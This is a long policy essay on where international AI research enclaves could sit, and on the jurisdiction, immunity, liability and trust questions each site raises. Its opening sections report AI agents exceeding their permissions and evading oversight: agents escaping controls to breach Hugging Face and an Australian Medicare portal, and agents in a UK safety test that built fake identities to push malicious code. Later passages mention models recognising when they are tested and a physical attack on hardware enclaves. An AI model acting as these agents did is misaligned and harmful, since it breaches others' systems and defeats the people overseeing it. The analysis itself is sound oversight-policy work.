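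*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 August that 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping the company's controls. By 25 August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, according to *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama AG over Hugging Face hack* (Four Signals, 2026), which relays a report by The Verge. State attorneys general usually investigate companies under consumer-protection laws, which let them demand documents without first suspecting a crime. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). A senator can summon witnesses through his committee but can't punish the company.

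Most of this was an American matter, since both companies are headquartered in the United States. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that agents also affected a dormant German wiki. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May. In Germany, prosecutors normally act on unauthorized access to data only if the victim complains or they see a special public interest, and the owner of an abandoned wiki may not know that anything happened.

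In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from nearly 100 pages of correspondence that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, and then used an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the message.

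OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent had also contacted three other government bodies, including the institute that had refused it data, but ministers concluded those interactions were normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

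The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. He also complained to Sam Altman and asked officials to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. The prime minister's department, the signals directorate and other agencies then carried out a rapid review. The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

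TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported in September that Albanese had warned of legal consequences, but none had followed by November. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* relays that answer but goes further than the police, adding that the agent had broken no current law. Australia's federal hacking offences cover conduct abroad that has results in Australia, so acting from abroad would not have protected OpenAI. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the company intended the access and knew it was unauthorized, either through its managers or a corporate culture that tolerated such behaviour. OpenAI describes the intrusion as unintended, and the police did not test that claim.

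The review recommended that the government consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it would apply to a company that develops an AI model that does harm and fails to take reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted the attack. The government also plans a regulator with power to impose large penalties on companies that don't report incidents quickly. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that notifying victims was currently voluntary.

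In Britain the operator was the government itself. Between 25 and 28 July the AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity test 122 times on seven models, giving the agents internet access and switching off the safeguards against misuse. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that an agent acted against real targets in ten runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer rejected. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

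The institute investigated itself and paused its riskiest cyber tests. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described the tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of tests that the institute had introduced with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. There is no public sign that police in any country opened a case. The Indian Express' *why AI companies must keep testing powerful AI models* reports that Narayan, the minister whose department runs the institute, stressed that it had caught the behaviour and stopped it quickly.

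A British prosecutor might not have been able to charge the institute anyway. Courts presume that an Act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, meaning the central government, unless its wording makes clear that it does. In 2017 the Supreme Court decided on this basis that a smoking ban did not apply in state prisons. The individual officials who set up a test lack this protection, but they would rarely have intended the harm.

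### The same attack from an enclave

An enclave has no outside connection, so an agent would have to escape, as OpenAI's agents did, before it could attack anyone. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had reached the internet from other companies' test environments and entered real organizations' systems, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic blamed mistakes in setting up the environments. An enclave would divide responsibility similarly, because the developer would supply the model and the research body might run the machines.

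If the enclave were in the developer's London office, a state whose systems came under attack could ask Britain to seize the logs. The American government could also press the company at its headquarters. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders can investigate an incident faster if they already have agreed access, so researchers in the enclave might help if their contract allowed it. If the enclave were in a government laboratory, the victim state would be asking the host government to investigate itself. If the host refused, the victim state could protest through diplomats, but it could not normally prosecute the host government in its own courts.

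The organization's building in The Hague would produce the oddest result. Functional immunity would cover a researcher whose approved experiment goes wrong, because running it is her job, but not one who steals weights. Suppose her experiment let a model break into the Medicare portal. Dutch police could not enter the building without consent unless the emergency clause applied, and Australia, as a party to the UN's 1946 Convention, would owe the organization the same immunities in its own courts. The Convention obliges the UN to cooperate with national authorities in the administration of justice, but the UN decides what cooperation requires. The developer's visiting engineers would ordinarily have no immunity, and prosecutors might charge them for that reason alone.

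| | Developer's London office | British government laboratory | Organization's building in The Hague |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft:** who can search the room? | British police, with a warrant | British police | Dutch police, only with consent |
| **Theft:** who can arrest the researcher? | British police | British police | Dutch police, outside the building or with consent |
| **Theft:** what could delay or prevent a trial? | Immunity, if Britain recognizes the research body; the Attorney General's consent for a spying charge | The same | The organization's view of whether she acted officially; diplomatic rank |
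| **Theft:** how could the United States try her? | Extradition, unless a judge prefers a British trial | The same | Extradition, if her offence carries more than a year in the Netherlands |
| **Attack:** who can stop the model? | The developer, or police with a warrant | The host government | The organization, or police in some emergencies |
| **Attack:** who controls the evidence? | The developer, subject to court orders | The host government | The organization |
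| **Attack:** whom could prosecutors charge? | The developer and its staff, if they can prove intent | Individual officials, but probably not the government | The developer's engineers; the organization's staff only after a waiver |

The table assumes that the research body runs the machines only in The Hague. If it also ran them in London, the research body rather than the developer would hold much of the evidence and decide whether to cooperate.

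### Jurisdiction on the Space Station

Shipowners and sailors disliked the *Lotus* judgment because an officer could face trial in any country whose ship he hit. States later agreed by treaty that after a collision on the high seas, only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may prosecute him. The 15 governments behind the International Space Station also settled jurisdiction in advance, in an agreement they signed in January 1998. The station belongs to no country, and people from rival states work there side by side.

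Each partner in the International Space Station registers the parts it supplies and keeps jurisdiction over them, much as a state does over a ship that flies its flag. Criminal jurisdiction mainly follows nationality. Under Article 22 of the station agreement, a partner may prosecute its own nationals for what they do anywhere on the station. If an Italian astronaut injured a Japanese one or damaged a Japanese module, Japan could ask Italy to discuss who should prosecute. Japan could then prosecute the Italian if, within 90 days of the discussion, Italy agreed or failed to give an assurance that it would put the case to its own prosecutors. A partner that extradites only under a treaty may treat the agreement as that treaty.

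An enclave treaty could borrow the deadline and the extradition clause almost unchanged, though 90 days is a long time when a thief may be selling the weights. The nationality rule would work badly in an enclave. It suits the space station because governments choose their astronauts and have little reason to protect one who damages the station. But a government that had recruited the Korean scientist to steal the weights could protect her by claiming the first right to try her and then saying that its prosecutors were considering the case. The treaty would do better to give the first right to the host state and the second to the developer's home state, and to require her own state to surrender or prosecute her if she reached home.

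Article 22 has not really been tested. In 2019 the astronaut Anne McClain was accused of looking at her estranged wife's bank account from the station. Both women were American, so no other country had a claim to jurisdiction, and prosecutors later charged the wife with lying to investigators. In 2018 the crew found a small hole in a Russian spacecraft docked at the station. The Russian state news agency TASS later published an unnamed source's claim that an American astronaut might have drilled it. NASA rejected this, and there is no public sign that Russia used the Article 22 procedure. The agreement has survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which is some evidence that rivals can keep such an arrangement going when each depends on the other's equipment.

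Under Article 21, patent law treats work done in a module as if it had happened on the territory of the state that registered the module. Work in the European laboratory may count as taking place in any of the European partner states. The United States had already passed a law in 1990 that treats inventions on American space objects as made in the United States. Article 21 determines which country's law applies to an invention, but not who owns it.

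An enclave would need a similar rule if, for example, the Korean scientist invented a way to detect deception while studying an American model in The Hague. The treaty could provide that, under patent and trade-secret law, anything done in the secure rooms counts as done in one named state. If that state were the United States, and Congress changed the Economic Espionage Act to match, prosecutors would no longer need to find an act in the United States, such as an email to Texas. A research body with many members might accept American law for theft but insist on Dutch law for its own discoveries.

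Article 21 also bars a partner from using its laws on secret inventions to stop a foreigner who made an invention in its module from applying for a patent in another partner state that protects classified applications. That clause would partly address the fear that a host government might classify a visiting scientist's work, although it covers patents, not papers.

A model that attacks outside systems has no nationality, but the enclave treaty could follow the example of the station's register and assign every machine in the secure rooms to a member state. That state would have to stop an attack, preserve the logs, and answer a victim state's request for evidence by a fixed date. It would also need an offence that covers attacks nobody intended, like the one Australia is considering. The organization would have to agree beforehand that its immunity did not cover people who had failed to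 take reasonable precautions.

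## Who pays, and where can an injured party sue?

A court can imprison the Korean scientist who copied the weights, but she will never earn enough to compensate the developer, so the developer will look for someone richer to sue. The best target is a rival company that used the stolen file, if it does business in a country whose courts will hear the claim, as Hytera did in the United States. If a foreign intelligence service bought the file, or nobody finds out who did, the developer can only sue whoever ran the enclave. When that is an international organization, the developer may have a good claim for breach of contract or negligence but no court that will hear it.

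### Suing a foundation or a state

When the enclave is at the developer's own site, the developer has an ordinary legal claim. If the research body is a private foundation, the developer can sue it in whichever court their contract names. Collecting damages is harder, because a small nonprofit may have little money beyond next year's salaries.

The developer must also show that the research body is responsible for what its researcher did. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons did not have to compensate staff whose payroll details an internal auditor had published online, because he was pursuing a private grudge and not doing his job. A researcher who sells model weights isn't doing her job either, so the contract should make the research body liable for its researchers' actions whatever their motives.

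At a government site, the developer would be suing the state. American law allows many such claims but protects officials' policy choices. In 2005 a federal appeals court let Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals pursue a claim against the US drug regulator, which had put the company's manufacturing secrets on its website. Because the law forbade officials to publish those secrets, publishing them was not a policy choice. A theft that the guards missed would make a weaker case, because how many guards to post is the kind of policy choice the law protects.

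A signed contract would help, since a company can sue the United States for breaking one. But American officials generally cannot promise unlimited compensation for a leak, because federal law bars agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided.

### Two programmers in Darmstadt

In 1977 a British firm placed two systems programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany. They worked there through a succession of companies until their contracts ran out at the end of 1990. They sued, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them employees of the agency. The agency claimed immunity, its council refused to waive it, and the German courts dismissed the case without ruling on whether the men were employees.

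The two men then complained that Germany had denied them access to a court. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the complaint. The judges accepted that immunity keeps individual governments from interfering with an organization, but said it mattered whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. They found that the men could have gone to the agency's own Appeals Board, which could decide whether they counted as staff, or sued the firms that had hired them out.

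The ruling was generous to Germany, since nobody knew whether the board would have heard the men's claims. The commission that then screened cases for the court had found no violation by only 17 votes to 15. But the test has had some effect. In 2009 Belgium's highest court denied immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organization, in a case brought by a dismissed employee, because the organization's internal appeals body was not independent enough.

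The 1999 test is weaker against the UN. In 2013 the European court let the Netherlands uphold the UN's immunity against relatives of men murdered at Srebrenica in 1995. The relatives had no other way to pursue their claim against the UN, but the court said that this did not automatically violate their rights. That case concerned a military operation under the Security Council. An enclave would not be one, so a developer could argue that the 1999 test should apply. If the developer's contract with the research body provided for arbitration, European judges would very probably accept that as a reasonable alternative and uphold the immunity.

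### Cholera in Haiti

American courts do not apply the European test to the UN. Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, and the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit, *LaVenture et al v United Nations*, put the toll at an estimated 10,000 deaths and close to a million illnesses. Victims accused the UN of bringing in peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera was endemic, without screening them. They said waste from the peacekeepers' base had seeped into a tributary of Haiti's main river.

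The United Nations Convention of 1946 obliges the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private disputes. The victims argued that the UN had forfeited its immunity by refusing to consider their claims. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed. The Convention's only stated exception to immunity is an express waiver, and the judges took this to rule out any others. They also reasoned that people who want one promise to depend on another normally write "if" or "provided that", and no such words link the UN's immunity to its duty to provide settlement. The UN never appeared in court, but the US government argued for its immunity, and the judges gave that view great weight.

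The UN acknowledged that month that it had played a role in the outbreak. It later announced a $400 million programme for Haiti, but governments gave only a small part of the money. A developer that lent its model to a UN enclave would have the same right to a settlement procedure as the Haitian victims and the same difficulty in enforcing it. But it could refuse to deliver the model until the UN signed an arbitration clause.

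The American government has since tried to narrow the UN's protection. Stempel's *US judge dismisses lawsuit accusing UN agency* (2025) reports that dozens of Israelis sued UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, accusing it of funnelling more than $1 billion that aided Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The Biden administration told the court that UNRWA was immune. In April 2025 the Trump administration argued that it was not, because it was merely affiliated with the UN. Judge Analisa Torres gave little weight to either submission and dismissed the suit that September, because the Convention's text covers the UN's subsidiary organs and she found that UNRWA is one. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case* calls this an easy case but criticizes her for making the plaintiffs disprove immunity. An appeal was pending in April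 2026, according to the U.S. government's *Statement of Interest* (2026) in another case.

If the ruling stands, an enclave inside the UN would keep its immunity in American courts even if a president wanted to remove that immunity. A body only affiliated with the UN would have weaker protection. Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) notes that the United States never joined the separate convention for specialized agencies.

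### The narrower American immunity

Many organizations in the United States rely instead on a 1945 federal statute that gives them the "same immunity" as foreign governments. For decades, judges in Washington took this to mean the almost complete immunity that foreign governments had in 1945.

The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in India. People living nearby sued, saying that pollution had harmed them and that the corporation had not enforced the loan's environmental conditions, according to the law firm Curtis (2020). In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that international organizations have only the immunity from lawsuits that foreign governments have today, which "generally does not extend to commercial activities", according to the legal publication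 The ALI Adviser. The plaintiffs still lost, because lower courts later found that the conduct their case was based on had taken place in India.

Few claimants have done better since. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Inter-American Development Bank's immunity from a suit by contractors the bank had punished after a corruption inquiry. The contractors had argued that the bank's activity was commercial and that it had waived its immunity (Justia, *Noah Rosenkrantz v. Inter-American Development Bank*, 2022).

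A group of Cuban doctors has got further. They allege that their work in Brazil was forced labour and that the Pan American Health Organization passed Brazil's payments to Cuba, keeping 5 percent. In March 2022 the same appeals court let their case continue. It also ruled that American courts could not directly apply the immunity clause in the World Health Organization's constitution. Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Immunity of International Organizations Since Jam v. IFC* explains that this left some organizations with only the 1945 statute as a source of immunity. On 14 August 2026 the court decided that the Pan American Health Organization could not immediately appeal an order to answer questions about whether its activity was commercial. The order covered ten requests for documents, two written questions and one witness. Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds Jurisdictional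 Discovery in FSIA Cases Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) quotes the judges as noting that nearly eight years had passed without a decision on whether the organization was immune.

A developer with a claim against an enclave could expect similar delays. If the research body had only the statute's protection and charged companies for its work, the developer could argue that its contract with the body was commercial. If the leak happened in Geneva, the developer would also have to show a sufficient link to the United States, and judges do not always accept an American company's lost profits as one. Winning would not guarantee payment. In 2024 the appeals court in Washington explained in *John Does 1-7 v. Taliban* that a creditor must overcome an organization's immunity from suit and then, separately, the immunity of its property.

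### What the parties can agree in advance

Arbitration is the usual substitute for a court. The European Space Agency's treaty requires the agency to provide for arbitration in its written contracts, except those with staff. The treaty also lets a member state go to an international tribunal over damage the agency has caused. If the research body's treaty had a similar clause, a developer's home state could use it on the company's behalf, provided that state was a member. The UN's standard contract terms provide for arbitration but rule out punitive damages and preserve the UN's immunity. American trade-secret law, by contrast, lets a judge add damages of up to twice the proven loss when the theft was wilful.

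American law lifts a government's immunity when it has agreed to arbitrate. *DC Circuit Rulings Strengthen Enforcement of Investment Treaty Awards Against Foreign Sovereigns*, from the law firm Whiteford, describes how Ukrainian companies with awards of roughly $208 million and $34 million overcame Russia's claim of immunity in Washington. The same exception should apply to international organizations under the 1945 statute. The UN Convention contains no such exception, so a developer would have to trust the UN to pay an award.

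The organization could instead waive its immunity in advance, but judges read waivers narrowly. In the later cholera case, the plaintiffs pointed out that the UN had repeatedly said it would accept liability for certain damage by its peacekeepers. The federal court in Brooklyn did not treat this as a waiver and dismissed the suit in 2017 (*LaVenture et al. v. United Nations et al.*, E.D.N.Y.). An appeals court agreed the next year. In Waite and Kennedy's case, the space agency's predecessor had agreed that German courts would hear certain staff disputes, but the lower German courts decided that the agreement did not bind the new agency. An enclave's waiver should therefore be in its treaty, cover the seizure of property as well as lawsuits, and bind any successor.

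Member states rarely pay an organization's debts unless they have promised to. After the International Tin Council collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds, the House of Lords ruled that its creditors could not sue the member governments. The governments eventually paid £182.5 million to settle. ITER's founding treaty also frees its members from liability. If damage costs more than ITER's budget and insurance can cover, the members can provide more money only by unanimous agreement.

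Nuclear power offers a more generous precedent. Under the Paris Convention and a supplementary treaty, which cover much of western Europe, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for accident damage up to a limit of at least €700 million. Governments then raise the total to as much as €1.5 billion. They accept this because the victims would be their own citizens. Voters would be less willing to cover an AI company's lost profits, so a state guarantee for an enclave is more likely to protect outsiders, such as a hospital that an escaped model attacked. The hospital would need the guarantee because it could not use the arbitration clause in the developer's contract, which it never signed.

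### An illustrative example

In this invented example, a research body has a budget of $40 million a year. Its contract caps its liability for a leak at $50 million, and it is insured for the same amount. It holds two models from one developer. A thief passes each model to a rival, which takes a fifth of the profit the developer still expected from that model.

| | Newest model | Last year's model |
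|---|---|---|
| Profit the developer still expected | $5 billion | $200 million |
| Loss to the rival | $1 billion | $40 million |
| Most the research body would pay | $50 million | $40 million |
| Share of the loss recovered | 5% | 100% |

Raising the cap would not help much. An insurer that expected a 1 in 100 annual chance of a $1 billion loss would have to charge at least $10 million a year, a quarter of the research body's budget. At 1 in 25, the premium would use up the whole budget. Many cyber policies also exclude the value of stolen trade secrets, so the research body might not find an insurer.

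Liability capped at this level would still be useful, since it would give the research body a reason to guard the model and an insurer a reason to inspect its security. For the newest model, though, the developer would rely almost entirely on prevention. To claim compensation, it would also have to prove that the leak came from the enclave, using logs that the research body might control. The parties could agree in the contract that a leaked file with the enclave copy's hidden marks counts as proof unless the research body shows that it came from somewhere else.

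### The researcher's own claims

Immunity protects a researcher when the developer sues her, but it also makes it harder for her to sue her employer. Many international organizations, including CERN, send staff disputes over dismissal or pay to the International Labour Organization's tribunal in Geneva. Like Waite and Kennedy, a visiting researcher might not count as staff. She could sue the university that pays her, but it may have had no part in the decision to send her home. An enclave's rules should let visitors use the tribunal too.

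Complaints against colleagues raise a similar problem. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a suit by Cynthia Brzak, who worked for the UN's refugee agency, because the UN and its officials were immune. She had accused the agency's head, Ruud Lubbers, of groping her, which he denied. The space agency partly solves this problem by letting its Appeals Board hear a case when the director general has refused to lift one staff member's immunity so that another can sue.

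Researchers at the other two sites have ordinary employment rights, mostly against their own employers. In February 2026 a federal judge let three American foreign service workers sue the State Department over benefits for Havana Syndrome, an unexplained illness among US officials (*State Department Fails to Toss Havana Syndrome Benefit Suit*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). A Korean scientist at an American government laboratory could not bring such a claim if her university in Seoul paid her.

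The same gap affects a researcher who reports that a model is dangerous. California's frontier AI law of 2025 protects certain employees of developers when they report catastrophic risks, but it probably wouldn't protect a visitor employed by a research body. The UN has had a policy against retaliation since 2005, and it now covers interns and contractors as well as staff. But it was written mainly for people who report misconduct inside the UN, which does not include a company's model deceiving its testers.

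An enclave agreement could fill much of this gap by treating a researcher's reports of danger, when made to named authorities, as part of her official duties. It would also have to deal with the developer's simplest way to retaliate, which is to object to her next visit. Compensation would be little use to her if the model was obsolete by the time she received it. The agreement should require the developer to give an arbitrator, within days, its reasons for objecting, and should let her keep working until the arbitrator decides.

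## How does each site shift trust between developers and states?

An arbitrator can keep a researcher working at the enclave only if the developer has given up the final say over who works there. At every site, the developer, its home state, the host state, the research body and that body's other member states divide such powers among themselves. The others have to trust any party that could gain by misusing its powers.

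The table gives the usual position when the home state and the host state differ, as they would if an American company's model were in London or The Hague. It is based on contracts with no unusual terms.

| | Developer's premises | Government site | International organization's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | Developer; host state, with a warrant | Host state | Research body; host state, in emergencies and for agreed inspections |
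| Switch off the model | Developer; home state, through the developer | Host state; developer, if it holds a key; home state, through the developer | Research body; developer, if it holds a key; home state, through the developer |
| Copy the weights | Developer | Developer; host state, secretly | Developer; research body's staff, secretly |
| Watch the researchers | Developer | Host state | Research body |
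| Choose the researchers | Developer; host state, by visas; home state, by export rules | Host state; home state, by export rules | Research body and member states; host state, by visas; home state, by export rules |
| Withhold findings | Developer | Host state, by classifying them; developer, by contract | Research body and member states; developer, by contract |
| Punish a breach | Host state; developer, by ending access; home state, if its law reaches | Host state; home state, if its law reaches | Host state, unless immunity prevents it; research body, by dismissal; home state, if its law reaches |

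Whoever runs the building has some influence over all seven powers. On its own premises, the developer needs to trust almost nobody. The researchers, whose findings could embarrass the developer, have to trust it to load the real model, leave their logs unread and redact only genuine secrets.

On a government site, both the developer and the foreign researchers depend on the host state. The developer has to trust that a government good at catching spies will not copy the model for its own agencies, and the researchers have to trust that it will not classify their results. Both also have to trust future governments, which may change the site's priorities. The British and American institutes changed theirs within about a year of opening.

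An enclave at an international organization requires trust in the research body's staff and in the governments on its council. Having more governments makes a finding harder to bury, if all of them must agree to bury it, but makes the weights easier to steal, because one thief is enough. As an invented example, suppose each of ten member states independently has a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If each state also has an independent 50 percent chance of wanting to bury a particular finding, the chance that all ten want to is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

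Real governments don't act independently, so the true gap would be smaller. The gap also depends on the voting rule. If publication required unanimity, one objection would block it, and the same finding would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being published. An enclave treaty should therefore require a vote to withhold a finding, not to publish one. It should also let very few people near the machines, however many states belong.

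At every site, the home state can order the developer to end access, bar researchers through export rules, and prosecute where its law reaches. Moving the enclave abroad protects only the copy and the notes already there. The other member states gain further powers only at the site in the table's last column. At the other two sites, they can only nominate scientists, call them home and stop paying.

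### What a chip can take over

People who test AI models with secret questions have a smaller version of this problem, since the tester wants to hide the questions and the developer wants to hide the model. The solutions in *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private testing, include a hardware enclave and an outside host that both sides trust. An international organization would be such a host, and a hardware enclave could reduce how much anyone has to trust it.

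The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that can be used to verify it. When a hardware enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in working memory, so a technician who inspects the machine should see only scrambled data. The chip also computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the results, producing a record called an attestation. An outside party compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to, and sends its files only if they match. It also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so nobody can pass off an old record as new. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the machine's operator and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat these protections.

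OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested the approach in 2024 with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. The hardware enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and both sides had to approve the code before it ran. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on one call, and only 71 seconds of that was computing time.

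*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents the pilot as proof that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce joint control over a test. The pilot showed that the procedure works, but neither side had a secret at stake, so it couldn't show whether they would rely on the procedure when they had secrets to protect.

In 2026, two outside groups tested Google DeepMind's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

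Trask, Messing and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge the gaps. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the software that handled its prompts, because some of Google's code stayed closed. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. Google therefore both owned the model and operated the machine, so the requirement that two separate parties collude protected the testers less than it might seem to. They still had to trust Google, though with fewer things than if they had typed their prompts into its ordinary service.

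These tests also relied on questions and answers, whereas enclave researchers would need to see inside the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes running the model in a hardware enclave. Researchers would work through a standard interface that returns useful signals about the model's internal computations but never the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. The paper describes three setups that divide trust differently, in the hope of persuading more developers to take part.

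According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for use. The interface still has to be built and tested, and it is the hardest part for an enclave. Researchers will want to run experiments that the designers of a standard interface didn't anticipate. But if the interface returned enough detail for any experiment, a thief might be able to reconstruct part of the model from results collected over time. The paper suggests a pilot facility with a limited scope, which seems the right way to find out how much detail the interface should return.

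Logs can get similar protection. In a verifiable log, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so deleting or altering an entry changes every later hash. The developer could keep each day's final hash without being able to read the researchers' notes. If the two sides later disagreed about a leak, the developer could use the hashes to check that nobody had rewritten the record. In OpenMined's 2024 pilot, each side could review a shared log of the project's actions. But actions that bypass the logging software don't appear in the log, so the attestation has to cover that software too.

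### What the machine's holder can still do

In the 2026 arrangement, the party that launches the hardware enclave has one special power, which is to turn it off. A government, developer, or international organization that launched the enclave could therefore stop an inconvenient experiment without seeing its contents.

The holder also has unsupervised physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD hardware enclaves. One was a key used to authenticate Intel machines' attestations, so a thief could have made a compromised machine look genuine. The Gemini tests used Intel's hardware enclaves. Intel and AMD do not promise that their chips will resist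 physical attacks of this kind.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had already said it was unclear how well current hardware would withstand a determined attacker, and warned that treaty inspections might need new chips. It estimated that secure tests of this kind were one to four years away. Large models run on many chips at once, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between the chips could reveal something about the model.

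An attestation also doesn't show that customers are using the same file, which was the problem Huawei's inspectors had in Banbury. To show that, the developer's public service would need to produce attestations as well.

Hardware enclaves make it harder to copy the weights or watch the researchers, but they don't affect visas, classification, redaction or criminal trials. Physical access is now the obvious way to attack them, so the machine room still needs guards and seals, and it still matters which state's police may enter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that could be built for auditors and what anyone has put in place.

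### Allied states

If scientists from Britain, Japan and Korea want to study an American company's newest model, the least bad site is probably an American government laboratory. Its main drawback is that it keeps foreigners out, but this affects allies least because they already have security agreements with the United States. The developer would also be more willing to deliver the model to its own government than to send it abroad.

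A joint laboratory could also have avoided the September 2026 dispute over the UK institute's access to new models, because British and American scientists working there together would not have had to wait for each other.

The case against a US site is that the same government would be both the developer's home state and the enclave's host, and it does not always exempt its allies from restrictions. Its June order to Anthropic made no exception for Britain or Japan. A similar order would lock allied scientists out of the model, the room and their own notes on the same day, whereas a laboratory in London would lose access only to the next model.

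Allies could reduce the damage by sending reviewed notes home every week and keeping last year's model at a site of their own. They would still be exposed, but a British laboratory that nobody can lock them out of is of limited use if American companies are not allowed to send it anything new.

### The United States and China

Neither government would send its companies' newest models to the other's laboratory, and neither would want the other's scientists inside its leading companies. That leaves an international organization's premises in a third country, where neither government controls the police. The research enclave should hold only models whose theft both sides could tolerate, which probably means last year's models. Hardware enclaves would help, because neither side could trust the other's engineers not to tamper with the machines.

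American and Chinese scientists can already study older models together without an enclave. Developers have published the weights of many capable models, and any university with enough chips can run them. An enclave would require a treaty and a building, and would attract spies from both countries. That seems a lot to accept for access to a closed model that is a little better. I find this objection close to decisive for an enclave meant for research.

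It has less force if the two governments want to check one narrow fact about a new model, such as whether it is the one that passed an agreed test. Arms control is a better precedent for that than a shared laboratory. From 1988 to 2001, under a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were posted outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors outside one in Utah. They checked what left the gates and did not watch production. Because each side had inspectors on the other's territory, each knew that obstructing them would invite the same in return.

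Washington and Beijing could each accept a few of the other's officials at a developer's site to check attestations and seals, but not to open the model. The site would then be a checkpoint rather than a research enclave. This arrangement also depends on whether anyone can make hardware enclaves that both governments trust, which is harder when American companies design the leading ones.

### A state that only buys the models

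Brazil has no company building frontier models, but its banks, schools and ministries may depend on foreign ones, so it wants to know whether those models are safe. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and that outsiders will need white-box access to account for this. Without that access, Apollo warns, governments may soon struggle to verify claims that a model will stay under control. Apollo sells such assessments, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

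An international organization would be the best place for Brazil's scientists because it is the only site where Brazil would have a vote on what to study and what to withhold, and where its scientists could have immunity for their reports. Brazil could also join other buyers in making access a condition of sale, which would be much harder for a developer to ignore than a demand from one buyer.

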